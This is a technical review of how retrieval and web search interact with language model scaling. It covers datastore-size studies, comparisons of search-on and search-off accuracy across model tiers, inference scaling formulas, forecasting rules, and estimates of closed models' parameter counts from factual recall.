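A model with 4 billion parameters or more usually needed only twice as much text to match the next size up, while the smallest model needed 6 to 10 times as much. This is one reason Ning and colleagues conclude that mid-sized models gain most from a larger corpus. The other is their estimate of how often each model used an available answer, which probably understates how often the largest model did so.

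But how large a datastore the smaller model needs to match the larger one depends on how far ahead the larger model is, and the last column shows that this lead shrinks. The 8-billion-parameter model needed only one shard to match the 14-billion-parameter model on WebQuestions because the two were already equally accurate. The paired models also get closer in size, from a ratio of 2.8 for the first pair to 1.75 for the last.

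Increasing the corpus from 1 shard to 12 helped the smallest model most in percentage points. Its exact-match score on Natural Questions rose by 8.4 points, and the gain shrank with every increase in model size, to 5.2 points for the largest model. On TriviaQA, the gain was 11.9 points for the smallest model and 8.7 for the largest. The larger corpus therefore flattened the scaling curve a little. The 14-billion-parameter model led the 0.6-billion-parameter model by 15.8 points on Natural Questions with one shard and by 12.6 with all twelve. The gap formula predicts this narrowing when the hit rate rises, and Ning and colleagues found that the retrieved chunks contained the answer more often as the corpus grew.

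With the full corpus, accuracy on Natural Questions still rose with model size, by about 12 points per tenfold increase in parameters between 0.6 and 4 billion, and by about 5 points per tenfold increase between 4 and 14 billion.

### Do the gains level off?

Shao and colleagues found no obvious saturation, while Singh's models had 91% of their largest gain with one datastore token per parameter. The experiments differ in several ways:

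| | Datastore | Model parameters | Search | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 30 million to 20 billion tokens | 30 million to 3 billion | Compressed index, 5 chunks | Gold-answer perplexity |
| Ning and colleagues | 22 to 264 million pages | 0.6 to 14 billion | Approximate index with reranking, 8 chunks | Exact match and F1 |
| Shao and colleagues | 14 billion to 1.4 trillion tokens, sampled from MassiveDS | 1 to 13 billion | Exact search, 3 passages | Accuracy |

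Singh's datastores and Shao's samples of MassiveDS overlap in size only between 14 and 20 billion tokens. This difference in range explains much of the apparent conflict, because the share of "the largest gain" that a datastore provides depends on the largest datastore tested. In Singh's formula, gains grow with the logarithm of datastore size, so they never stop growing. Extended to 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula predicts a gain 25% larger than at 20 billion. A datastore of 1 billion tokens would then give a model with 1 billion parameters about two thirds of the largest gain instead of 82%.

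That extension may be wrong, though. Singh and colleagues also tried a formula in which the gain approaches a ceiling, and it fitted about as well, with an average error of 6.30% compared with 6.29% for the formula without a ceiling. We therefore can't tell from their data whether the gain keeps growing slowly or levels off.

Shao's results also show more levelling off than the phrase "without obvious saturation" suggests. In a side test of different retrievers, Llama 2 7B used a random tenth of MassiveDS and scored 33.2% on Natural Questions and 49.2% on MMLU. With all of MassiveDS, it scored 34.6% and 49.3%. The tenth therefore provided more than four fifths of the full datastore's gain from retrieval on Natural Questions and nearly all of it on MMLU, although the two tests may have used slightly different settings, since their perplexities do not match. Accuracy can keep rising when datastore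 size is plotted on a logarithmic axis, even if most of the gain comes from the first tenth of the data.

If a web page averages around 1,000 tokens, Ning's corpora held about 22 to 264 billion tokens, which is the lower part of Shao's range. Ning and colleagues report that gains from each added shard became too small to tell from noise after about five shards. This alone would not show saturation, because going from one shard to two doubles the corpus and going from eleven to twelve adds only 9%. Doublings are a fairer test. Averaged over the five models, exact match rose as follows:

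| | 1 to 2 shards | 2 to 4 shards | 4 to 8 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3.3 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| TriviaQA | 5.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

The gains shrink faster than a logarithmic law would predict, but the last four shards still added 1.4 points on TriviaQA. The slowdown came later for the smallest model, which gained nearly 3 points on each test between 4 and 8 shards, while the three largest gained almost nothing. The questions that the larger models still got wrong may have been ones that the search could not help with.

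Poor search can make the gains level off too. *When More Documents Hurt RAG* (2026) used 32 questions and 16 documents that contained their answers. As the researchers added other documents, until there were 1,128 in total, the share of relevant documents that the search placed in its top ten results fell from 100% to 75%. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026), a similar measure fell from 100% to 55% as the collection grew from 10 passages to 2,489. Both tests kept the useful documents fixed, so they don't measure the benefit of the new pages with answers that a growing web collection also adds.

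Shao and colleagues took several steps against this. They removed duplicates, which otherwise made accuracy on Natural Questions level off sooner. They also removed passages of fewer than 13 words, after the top result for a question about when the Eagles last won the Super Bowl was "Eagles won the Super Bowl." Reranking raised accuracy further, and a reranker given the correct answers raised it even more, so the ordinary search had ranked some useful passages too low. Singh's simpler search may have missed more such passages.

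A datastore's contents can matter more than its size. On Natural Questions, retrieving from the 2018 Wikipedia alone worked as well as retrieving from all of MassiveDS, because the people who wrote the reference answers had used Wikipedia from that year. A random tenth of MassiveDS contains only about a tenth of that Wikipedia, so some of the apparent benefit of a larger datastore comes from its greater chance of including the right article. Lyu and colleagues found a similar pattern with Llama 3.1 8B on exams and mathematics. Their whole datastore raised the average score from 48.3% to 52.2%, but its mathematical text alone raised it to 51.6%.

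How much a larger datastore helps also depends on the measure. Even a small datastore has text on most subjects, which can be enough to lower gold-answer perplexity. To name the winner of an obscure award, however, a model needs one of the few pages that mention it, and a larger datastore is more likely to have one. We therefore expect perplexity to level off at a smaller datastore size than accuracy on rare facts. Loss on ordinary text, the measure used for RETRO, can keep falling because the datastore contains passages that overlap with the test text. When Shao and colleagues removed such passages, most of the improvement in loss disappeared, while accuracy on Natural Questions hardly changed.

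The studies therefore conflict mostly because they cover different ranges and use different measures, but part of the conflict is unresolved. Both studies use Natural Questions, but Singh's models were too small to give a usable accuracy curve on it, and Shao and colleagues did not test samples of MassiveDS below 14 billion tokens. None of these studies tests one family of models on rare facts with datastores ranging from millions of tokens to a trillion, so we don't know where accuracy on such questions levels off, or whether that point depends on model size.

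## Current models with search switched on and off

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose which text to search and how to search it, but many people now use models that write their own queries and search the live web. Developers seldom publish the sizes of these models, so most comparisons below use capability tiers, such as a developer's cheap and expensive models, instead of parameter counts.

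### Questions about fusion research

*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, in which a laser or other driver compresses a fuel capsule until it ignites. The questions require explanations, derivations and calculations, and only one is multiple-choice. Three language models graded each answer out of 100, giving at most 40 to any answer with a critical physics error.

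The researchers, from Los Alamos National Laboratory and NVIDIA, compared Gemma 4, an open Google model, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a frontier model from earlier in 2026. Each model answered alone and with evidence from two programs that search the literature:

| | Closed-book | With URSA | With Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 64.5 |

Retrieval cut GPT-5.4's lead over Gemma from 28.5 points to about 15. GPT-5.4's gains were too small to distinguish from chance, although it was still 37 points short of a perfect score. If we count missing points as errors, retrieval removed 21–23% of Gemma's errors and only 2–4% of GPT-5.4's. This differs from Fang's experiment, where retrieval removed about 23% of errors at every model size.

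Radha and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps when it fills a gap in a model's knowledge. Gemma made fewer critical physics errors with retrieved text, while GPT-5.4 hardly improved. The type of question probably matters too, since every model did worst on numerical calculations, where a relevant paper may not prevent a mistake. With only two models, from different developers, the study can't show where between them the benefit fades. GPT-5.4 was also one of the three graders, though the graders did not know which model had written an answer.

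### Cheap and expensive models from one developer

Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Search from Reasoning*, provide a better comparison of tiers. They tested two OpenAI models and two Google models, along with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and 500 from FreshQA, which tests recent knowledge. The models date from 2024 and 2025. In the table, "search" means the developer's own web search, and all scores are in per cent:

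| | SimpleQA, closed-book | SimpleQA, search | Gap | FreshQA, closed-book | FreshQA, search | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9.7 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 45.8 | 62.8 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 88.0 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 74.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.3 | 85.9 | 53.6 | 61.0 | 75.2 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.9 | 88.7 | 33.8 | 62.6 | 75.6 | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.2 | 90.5 | 68.3 | 52.6 | 75.2 | 22.6 |

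On SimpleQA, search nearly erased the accuracy gap between model tiers. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o mini fell from 25 points to 2.4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Flash fell from 23 to 2.8. In 2022, a 7-billion-parameter Gopher model with Google results beat the closed-book 280-billion-parameter model by a few points. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o mini with search beat closed-book Gemini 2.5 Pro by 31 points.

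The leads shrank slightly more than the gap formula predicts. Search removed 84% of GPT-4o mini's errors. If both models used the results perfectly, and search was equally likely to find facts a model knew and facts it didn't, GPT-4o should have kept 16% of its lead, or 4 points. We would expect a smaller lead if search engines most easily find the facts that GPT-4o had already memorised. But each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so chance could also explain the difference.

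With search on, GPT-4o kept 11 points of its 14-point lead on FreshQA, where search removed only about a third of each OpenAI model's errors. On HotpotQA, the multi-step test, search hardly changed GPT-4o's score. Exact-match accuracy fell from 38.1% to 37.6%, while F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.54. Exact match may hide some gains from search because it counts a correct answer as wrong if it contains extra words, and in one run Claude Sonnet 4 began 78% of its answers with "Based on the search results".

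The researchers also connected the same models to outside search providers. These are the SimpleQA results, with the providers in rough order of accuracy:

| Provider | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Lead | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily | 70.3 | 74.6 | 4.3 | 67.8 | 72.1 | 4.3 |
| Exa | 73.3 | 75.7 | 2.4 | 66.9 | 72.2 | 5.3 |
| Firecrawl | 80.8 | 81.2 | 0.4 | 82.6 | 83.9 | 1.3 |
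| Serper | 81.9 | 82.0 | 0.1 | 82.2 | 84.2 | 2.0 |
| BrightData | 86.4 | 85.4 | −1.0 | 85.3 | 86.5 | 1.2 |

The expensive models had larger leads with the weaker providers, as the formula predicts for a lower hit rate.

The opposite can happen on harder questions. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's search, but only 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, improved with all three, scoring 42.4% with OpenAI's search, 40.3% with Tavily and 31.9% with DuckDuckGo. GPT-5.4 led by 28 points with OpenAI's search but by less than 1 point with Tavily. It had more correct answers to lose to poor search results, and it apparently made much better use of good ones. OpenAI may also have trained it to work with its own search tool.

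Search adds little when a question can't be answered just by finding a fact. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 899 expert-level questions with ten options each. Every option is a different combination of statements, so a model has to judge several statements at once. The best of 42 models scored 53% without search. Web search raised the scores of the five models tested with it by only 1.5 to 5.2 points, though all five had ample room to improve.

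Search made some strong models worse at estimating numerical quantities. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), search raised the median error of Gemini Pro by 77% and of Claude Sonnet by 140%, while the cheaper Gemini Flash showed no significant change. GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four in this set-up, was the only one to improve, though not significantly. The test used only 25 questions from each dataset.

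### Better retrieval or more reasoning

In many products, search strength and model strength vary together. Anand, Santra and colleagues (2026) varied them separately in *One Size Does Not Fit All!* by combining several retrievers with different levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before answering. Raising reasoning effort is another way to get better answers from a model, though it is different from increasing model size.

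The three retrievers, from weakest to strongest, were BM25, a neural retriever, and the neural retriever with a reranker. With gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, switching from BM25 to the reranked retriever raised exact match on HotpotQA by 18.5 to 21.4 points, depending on reasoning effort. Going from low to high effort added only 4.7 points with BM25 and 7.6 with the reranked retriever, so better retrieval increased the gain from extra reasoning. On MuSiQue, which has harder multi-step questions, high effort added half a point with BM25 and 3.3 points with the reranked retriever.

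This table shows exact match for three open models, with the retrieval results at their highest reasoning setting:

| | TriviaQA, closed-book | TriviaQA, BM25 | TriviaQA, reranked | HotpotQA, closed-book | HotpotQA, BM25 | HotpotQA, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5 | 56.7 | 66.1 | 20.7 | 30.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.6 | 57.1 | 66.8 | 21.3 | 27.8 | 50.9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 55.8 | 52.1 | 60.1 | 27.1 | 26.8 | 50.5 |

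Gemma scored highest without retrieval, and it was the only one of the three models whose scores fell with BM25 on these tests. With the reranked retriever, the three models scored within about 1 point of each other on HotpotQA, compared with more than 6 points without retrieval. The runs without retrieval may have used less reasoning, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

### Models that write their own queries

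A model that writes its own search queries can raise the hit rate h by writing better queries or by searching again when a result is irrelevant. The hit rate then differs between models, which changes what the gap formula predicts.

Suppose a weak model has a closed-book accuracy of 10% and a use rate of 60%, and a strong model has 50% and 90%, with no distraction. If the hit rate is 50% for both, the gap between search on and search off is 27 points for the weak model and 22.5 for the strong one. If the strong model's better queries raise its hit rate to 80%, its gap becomes 36 points. The gap then widens with capability, even though the strong model has far fewer questions it can't answer closed-book.

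Some evidence suggests that hit rates do depend on the model. In *IREA* (2026), Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters rewrote the input to make it easier to search with, and retrieval generally improved with model size. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), two models of similar size used the same DuckDuckGo tool on French trivia questions. Qwen3.5-9B improved from 47% to 79%, while the older Llama 3.1 8B improved from 51% to 63%. The researchers suggest that the newer model wrote better queries, perhaps because of training in tool use. If so, parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much a model gains from search.

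Splitting a question into simpler ones and searching for all of them does not always improve accuracy. When Anand tested this with gpt-oss-20b at high effort, it lowered exact match on HotpotQA from 51.6% to 48.8% but raised the score on FRAMES, whose questions often combine several conditions, from 17.6% to 20.4%.

BrowseComp is a harder test of search. Its answers are short and easy to check but difficult to find, because each question describes its target through several linked conditions. BrowseComp-Plus uses similar questions with a fixed collection of documents, many of them misleading. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) notes that models cannot answer these questions without documents. Because closed-book accuracy is near zero, the retrieval gap roughly equals the score with search. A stronger model that searches better will therefore have a wider gap, since its closed-book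 score does not rise as well. HotpotQA is less suitable for testing search, because the systems tested in *DeepStress* often answered its questions correctly from memory even when every document they received was false.

In *Search-R1*, the larger model gained more, which fits this prediction, but the results come from ordinary question sets. A direct test would need models of several sizes from one family, all searching the BrowseComp-Plus collection with the same tools.

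### Opening the page

Finding the right page is not enough if the model never opens it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked about 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a footballer's club. In their controlled test, which covered 223 of these facts, every model received the same ten search results whatever query it wrote, and it could then open the pages. This removes differences in query writing. The table gives accuracy at judging whether a claim was still true, for models of known size:

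| | Parameters, total | Closed-book | With search | Gap | Searches with no page opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 58.4% | 85.4% | 27.0 | 76.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 52.1% | 92.4% | 40.3 | 7.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 45.7% | 77.2% | 31.5 | 64.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 51.0% | 93.1% | 42.1 | 2.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 53.6% | 93.8% | 40.2 | 13.4% |

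Without search, accuracy stays near the 50% expected from guessing, as it should for facts that changed after training. The gain from search does not track model size. The three models that usually opened pages gained 40 to 42 points, although the largest of them has 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. The two that relied mostly on the short excerpts in the search results gained 27 and 31.5 points. The scores exclude questions a model declined to answer, so they do not all cover the same questions.

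In a further test with 50 outdated claims about athletes, Walters and colleagues put the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt. Gemma accepted none of the claims, compared with 14 of 50 when it had to search. For gpt-oss-20b, the number fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Qwen3 8B still accepted 8 of 49, down from 16. Its remaining errors came from failing to use the page in its prompt. When the researchers examined such failures inside Qwen, the athlete's new club ranked above the old one in some of the later layers, but the old club ranked higher just before the output.

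### How accuracy grows with the amount of text read

A model that searches repeatedly also reads more text, so it uses more compute for each answer. In *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yue, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied how to get the most accurate answers from a given amount of compute, which they measured as the total number of tokens the model read across all calls for one question. All their main tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, on four sets of multi-step questions.

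They could add documents or worked examples, each with its own documents. They could also let the model work through up to five rounds, asking a simpler question in each round and retrieving text to answer it. The table averages accuracy over the four question sets, taking the best method for each set in the last column:

| Maximum tokens read | Documents only | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 39.2% | 42.2% |
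| 32,000 | 40.6% | 45.1% |
| 128,000 | 42.2% | 55.2% |
| 1 million | – | 57.8% |
| 5 million | – | 58.2% |

Yue and colleagues describe the best accuracy as nearly linear in the logarithm of the number of tokens, up to about a million, but the averages rise less evenly. Going from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens added 10 points, while the next eightfold increase added less than 3. The large step comes where the method with several rounds overtakes the others. Using several rounds also found a larger share of the relevant documents, a relative increase of 22% on average, so much of the gain came from better searches as well as from more text.

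They also fitted a formula for k documents, m worked examples and n rounds:

g(accuracy) ≈ (0.325 − 0.067 × i_doc) × log k + (0.101 − 0.008 × i_ex) × log m + 0.177 × log n − 0.730

Here g is the inverse of an S-curve, applied after accuracy is rescaled to make different tests comparable. The terms i_doc and i_ex measure how much the first document and the first example help on a given test. The minus sign before 0.067 means that later documents add less when the first one helped a lot. With some outliers removed, the formula explained about 90% of the variation. When it was fitted to runs of up to 128,000 tokens and used to choose settings for a million tokens, those settings came within 2.8% of the best accuracy on average.

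The formula does not include model size. Its constants describe Gemini 1.5 Flash, and another model would need its own. Yue and colleagues did not fit the formula to several sizes in one model family, which would show whether larger models gain more from each extra document.

Zhou, Ao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Scaling Law for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, did include the size of the answering model. They tested OPT, a family of older Meta models, at five sizes from 1.3 to 30 billion parameters, and fitted a power law with a ceiling. For Natural Questions it is

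F1 = 0.298 − 0.294 / S^0.223

where S is the number of parameters, apparently in millions, since that unit gives values in the range they plot. F1 rises from about 0.24 for the smallest model to 0.27 for the largest. Each tenfold increase in size closes 40% of the remaining distance to the ceiling, so the gains get steadily smaller instead of staying equal, as they would under log-linear scaling.

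The fit is very close, but it has three constants and only five data points. Zhou and colleagues did not fit a matching curve without retrieval, so their law can't show whether retrieval made the slope steeper or flatter. The models received 50 documents in a 2,048-token window, which leaves about 40 tokens per document if all of them are to fit.

For the number of documents, they fitted an S-curve that levels off. They then combined everything in one formula:

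F1 = A / (1 + exp(−z)) + δ

z = a × log(retriever size) + b × log(answering model's size) + document term + window term − B

In this form, a better retriever has the same effect on z as a larger answering model. Improving retrieval would therefore act like multiplying model size by a fixed factor, shifting the curve sideways without changing its ceiling. However, the published constants do not reproduce the measured scores. For Natural Questions, they give an F1 between 0.20 and 0.21 for every combination of sizes tested, well below the 0.24 to 0.27 that the simpler formula gives. Zhou and colleagues warn that the combined fit may not always be reliable.

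### What comparisons of commercial systems cannot show

A commercial system combines a model with a search engine, instructions and rules for when to search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five commercial models with their developers' search tools, and describes its comparison as one between products rather than between models in isolation. For three of the five, switching search on also required a second call to convert the first response into the required format.

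The same model can give different results depending on the search tool or interface. Walters and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gained 35 points with their fixed list of search results and 42 with OpenAI's own search. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared a chat interface with the developer API on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. The chat interface was less accurate than the API without search but more accurate with it (84.4% against 80.6%).

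Price and tier are also poor proxies for model size. A more expensive model may have more parameters, better training or more reasoning per answer, and each could affect closed-book accuracy and the use of search results differently. Published sizes can be ambiguous too. gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, fewer than Qwen3 8B uses. A scaling curve would look quite different depending on whether it plotted accuracy against total parameters or against those used per token.

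## What follows for scaling laws and forecasts

Kaplan's law predicts a model's loss on ordinary text from its size, training data or training compute. Connecting a finished model to a search engine changes none of these, so the law and closed-book accuracy curves remain as accurate as before. But neither can predict how well the model answers with retrieved text. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored from 70% to 86% on SimpleQA depending on the search provider.

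A law for the whole system would also have to predict the hit rate, use rate and distraction loss, which depend on the datastore and the retriever as well as on the model. The interaction law that Singh and colleagues fitted includes datastore size but assumes a fixed retriever.

Training with special data or with retrieval can change the closed-book scaling law. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained on anonymised text so that they would learn few facts. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, ordinary models improved from 12.5% to 34.7% between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, while models trained on anonymised text improved from 0.7% to 3.9%. A curve fitted to the ordinary models would badly overestimate the factual recall of the others.

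### Four rules for adding retrieval

To forecast open-book accuracy, we have to assume something about how the benefit of retrieval changes as models grow. Let K(C) be the closed-book accuracy of a model trained with compute C. Four simple rules are:

| Rule | Open-book accuracy | Retrieval gap as models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gain | K(C) + g | Stays the same |
| Constant error ratio | 1 − r × (1 − K(C)) | Shrinks in proportion to closed-book errors |
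| Constant compute multiplier | K(m × C) | Is widest where the closed-book curve is steepest |
| Gain that depends on size | K(C) + g × (C / C1)^s | Grows if s is positive, shrinks if s is negative |

Here g is the gain in accuracy, r is the error ratio, and m is the compute multiplier. In the last rule, g is the gain for a model trained with compute C1.

Retrieval can raise accuracy by a constant amount over a limited range of model sizes, as it did for the T5 forecasting models given selected and summarised articles. The gain can't stay constant indefinitely, because accuracy would eventually pass 100%. If retrieval instead cuts the error rate by a constant proportion, accuracy stays below 100% but rises less steeply with model size.

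A constant multiplier shifts the whole curve sideways. On an S-curve, that shift alone makes the gap widen and then narrow, even if models of every size use text the same way. A rising use rate is therefore only one possible explanation for a widening gap. The size-dependent rule is more flexible, but with a single exponent the gap can only grow or only shrink.

Over part of the curve, a constant compute multiplier looks like one of the other rules. In the middle of an S-curve, where accuracy is nearly linear in log compute, it adds a nearly constant number of points. Higher up, it comes closer to multiplying errors by a constant ratio. If errors fell as a power of compute, C^−b, that ratio would be exactly constant, because multiplying compute by m would always multiply errors by m^−b.

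The models trained by Fang and colleagues come fairly close to this. From the smallest model to the largest, closed-book errors on MMLU fell roughly in proportion to C^−0.16. At that rate, removing 23% of the errors takes 5.2 times the compute, close to their average multiplier of 4.9.

### Extending the MMLU curve tenfold

The largest of these models used 7.34 × 10^23 operations. Ten times that is 7.34 × 10^24, or 296 times the compute at the midpoint of Fang's S-curve. The base-10 logarithm of 296 is 2.47, so the curve gives

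closed-book accuracy = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + exp(−0.7968 × 2.47)) = 0.856

An error ratio of 0.77 reduces the error rate from 14.4% to 11.1%, so open-book accuracy is 88.9%. If we instead use a multiplier of 4, we read the curve at 1,184 times the midpoint compute and get 88.6%.

The table also includes the other two rules and a more distant point. The constant gain is the largest model's gap of 5.5 points. The size-dependent gain starts from the same gap and shrinks by about 30% with each tenfold increase in compute, the average rate of decline across Fang's models.

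| | 10 times the largest compute | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 85.6% | 92.2% |
| Constant gain of 5.5 points | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| Constant error ratio of 0.77 | 88.9% | 94.0% |
| Constant multiplier of 4 | 88.6% | 92.9% |
| Gain that shrinks with size | 89.5% | 94.0% |

At a thousand times the compute, the constant-gain forecast exceeds the 94.07% ceiling that Fang and colleagues assumed. The error-ratio and multiplier forecasts still differ by only about 1 point.

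At ten times the compute, the two predictions differ by 0.3 points, too little to measure. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a score near 89% has a margin of about half a point either way from chance alone. Fang's individual models also scored up to 2.3 points above or below the fitted curve. Which prediction is higher also depends on the curve used. Fitting the lopsided S-curve from Krajewski's group to the same five closed-book scores gives 85.4% without retrieval, 88.7% with the error ratio and 88.9% with the multiplier.

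The two rules are easier to tell apart with small models. Starting from the smallest model's closed-book score of 48.7%, the error ratio predicts 60.5% with retrieval and the multiplier predicts 56.6%. The model scored 60.6% with the full datastore, which favours the error ratio. But when it searched only its own training text, it scored 58.6%, about halfway between the two predictions. Several training runs at each of several small sizes would be a more useful test than one run of a very large model.

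These numbers illustrate the rules and are not a forecast for current models, since 7.34 × 10^24 operations is less than the 2 × 10^25 that Davidson and colleagues cite as a common estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Training methods also change. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found that, across 30 open models, MMLU scores at a fixed model size rose by about 0.6 points a month. At that pace, three weeks of progress in training methods would outweigh the difference between the two rules.

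### Counting retrieval as effective compute

Forecasters often count better methods as extra "effective compute", which is actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Davidson and colleagues defined a compute-equivalent gain that lets forecasters include retrieval as another multiplier, but its value varies greatly by task.

Their estimated gains for Toolformer vary by task. Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools, including a search engine and a calculator. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, which implies a gain of more than 20. The gain was more than 7 on another set of question-answering tests. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

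A large multiplier can also mean that extra training does little, as with Fang's STEM subjects. Web browsing and picking the best of several answers improved a 760-million-parameter GPT-3 model on TruthfulQA more than scaling it to 175 billion parameters would have. Davidson and colleagues put the multiplier for that gain at over 220, but they warn in general that such figures may reflect a baseline that barely improves with more training. The multiplier has no meaning when a model can't do the task at all without the tool, as with questions about events after its training data ends or search puzzles like those in BrowseComp.

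The gain from retrieval can also change with model size. Davidson and colleagues declined to extrapolate their gains to larger models. They expected larger models to benefit more from many such techniques, partly because small versions of Toolformer had struggled to learn to use tools. On MMLU, however, Fang's published multipliers fell from 5.3 for the smallest model to 2.9 for the largest. Actual compute grew 130-fold between those two models, but effective compute with retrieval grew only 71-fold. A forecaster who applied the smallest model's multiplier throughout would overestimate the growth in effective compute.

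Even a constant multiplier raises effective compute only once. If training compute grew fourfold every year, a multiplier of 4 would bring a given MMLU score forward by one year, and later progress would continue at the old rate. Faster growth would require retrieval to keep improving. Multiplying the gains from several techniques may also overstate their combined effect. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns from combining techniques, although retrieval and repeated sampling kept almost all of their separate gains when combined in Fang's tests.

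### Scores with and without tools

Adding search can change a score far more than switching to a better model does. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o mini scored 9.7% without search and GPT-4o scored 88.0% with it. A forecaster who drew a trend line through those two scores would attribute the whole 78-point gap to the better model. GPT-4o's lead was 25 points when neither model used search and 2.4 points when both did.

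The error can also go the other way. If small models have search and large ones do not, plotting them together makes size look useless or even harmful. Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.0% on SimpleQA with Fang's retrieval system, well above the closed-book scores of much larger models. Published results therefore need labels for tool use, and forecasters need separate trend lines for closed-book and open-book accuracy. The open-book line also needs a fixed retrieval system, or it will combine progress in models with progress in search.

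Li compared published benchmark scores with model size, excluding results that used search. Scores on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, hardly changed over time for open models of a given size (0.03 points a month), while scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. A trend in closed-book factual recall therefore mostly reflects model size, while a trend in reasoning also reflects better training.

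### Estimating a closed model's size from what it knows

This stability may let researchers use factual recall to estimate the size of models whose developers don't publish it. Li tested open models on about 1,300 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, such as the year a museum was founded or the research field of a computer scientist. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by 15.9 points with each tenfold increase in size (R² = 0.91). Li then used this fitted line to estimate a closed model's parameter count from its accuracy.

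The estimates are rough. When Li left out one open model at a time and predicted its size, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% range extends a factor of 3.2 above and below each estimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, estimated at 4.7 trillion parameters, that range is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, accuracy tracked the total number of parameters more closely than the number used per token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). Total parameters are therefore the better choice for a closed-book plot of factual recall.

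An earlier version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* traced much of that figure to the scoring. The code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper stated otherwise. This inflated small models' scores and made the fitted line too shallow, so a high score implied too large a model. The critique also flagged 131 of the original 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which the critics did not trust either.

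Li replied with twelve combinations of scoring rules and reference models, which produced estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The criticism did not overturn the link between accuracy and the logarithm of model size. That link is better evidence about how factual recall scales than about the size of any one product.

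Hidden retrieval would invalidate the method's size estimates. If accuracy rises 15.9 points per tenfold increase in model size, a model that gained 10 points from search would appear 4.3 times its real size, and one that gained 30 points would appear 77 times its real size. Li argues that developers were probably not secretly using search, because no model scored above about 28% on the most obscure questions. This evidence is indirect, since a search program could also fail on those questions.

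Even without search, accuracy can be a poor measure of what a model has stored. Reasoning before answering raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points, the gain Li's line predicts from a twelvefold increase in size. Refusals lower scores. Li estimates Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion parameters and the older Opus 4.5 at 892 billion, and attributes the newer model's lower estimate to more frequent refusals, so these figures are lower bounds.

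*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) also obtains lower bounds on model size, using how accurately models reproduce well-known texts. That method would fail too if a model could look up the texts.

### Does retrieval reduce the need for larger models?

If facts take up many parameters and search can supply them, a much smaller model might do the same work as a large one. The software engineer Sean Goedecke made this argument in 2025 in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* A large model looking for the most important email in an inbox also has to compute with the weights that store the plot of a television series. Adding a short summary from a search when the model needs background would take far less computation.

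Andrej Karpathy, the designer of nanochat, calls such a small model a "cognitive core", which *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* defines as a model with a few billion parameters that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible in exchange for capability. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy predicted that in about 20 years even a billion-parameter model could hold a productive conversation. It would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up. Gawronsky, in *The Arrival of the Cognitive Core*, argues that this prediction has come true early. Goedecke notes that Sam Altman has also described such a model as a goal of OpenAI.

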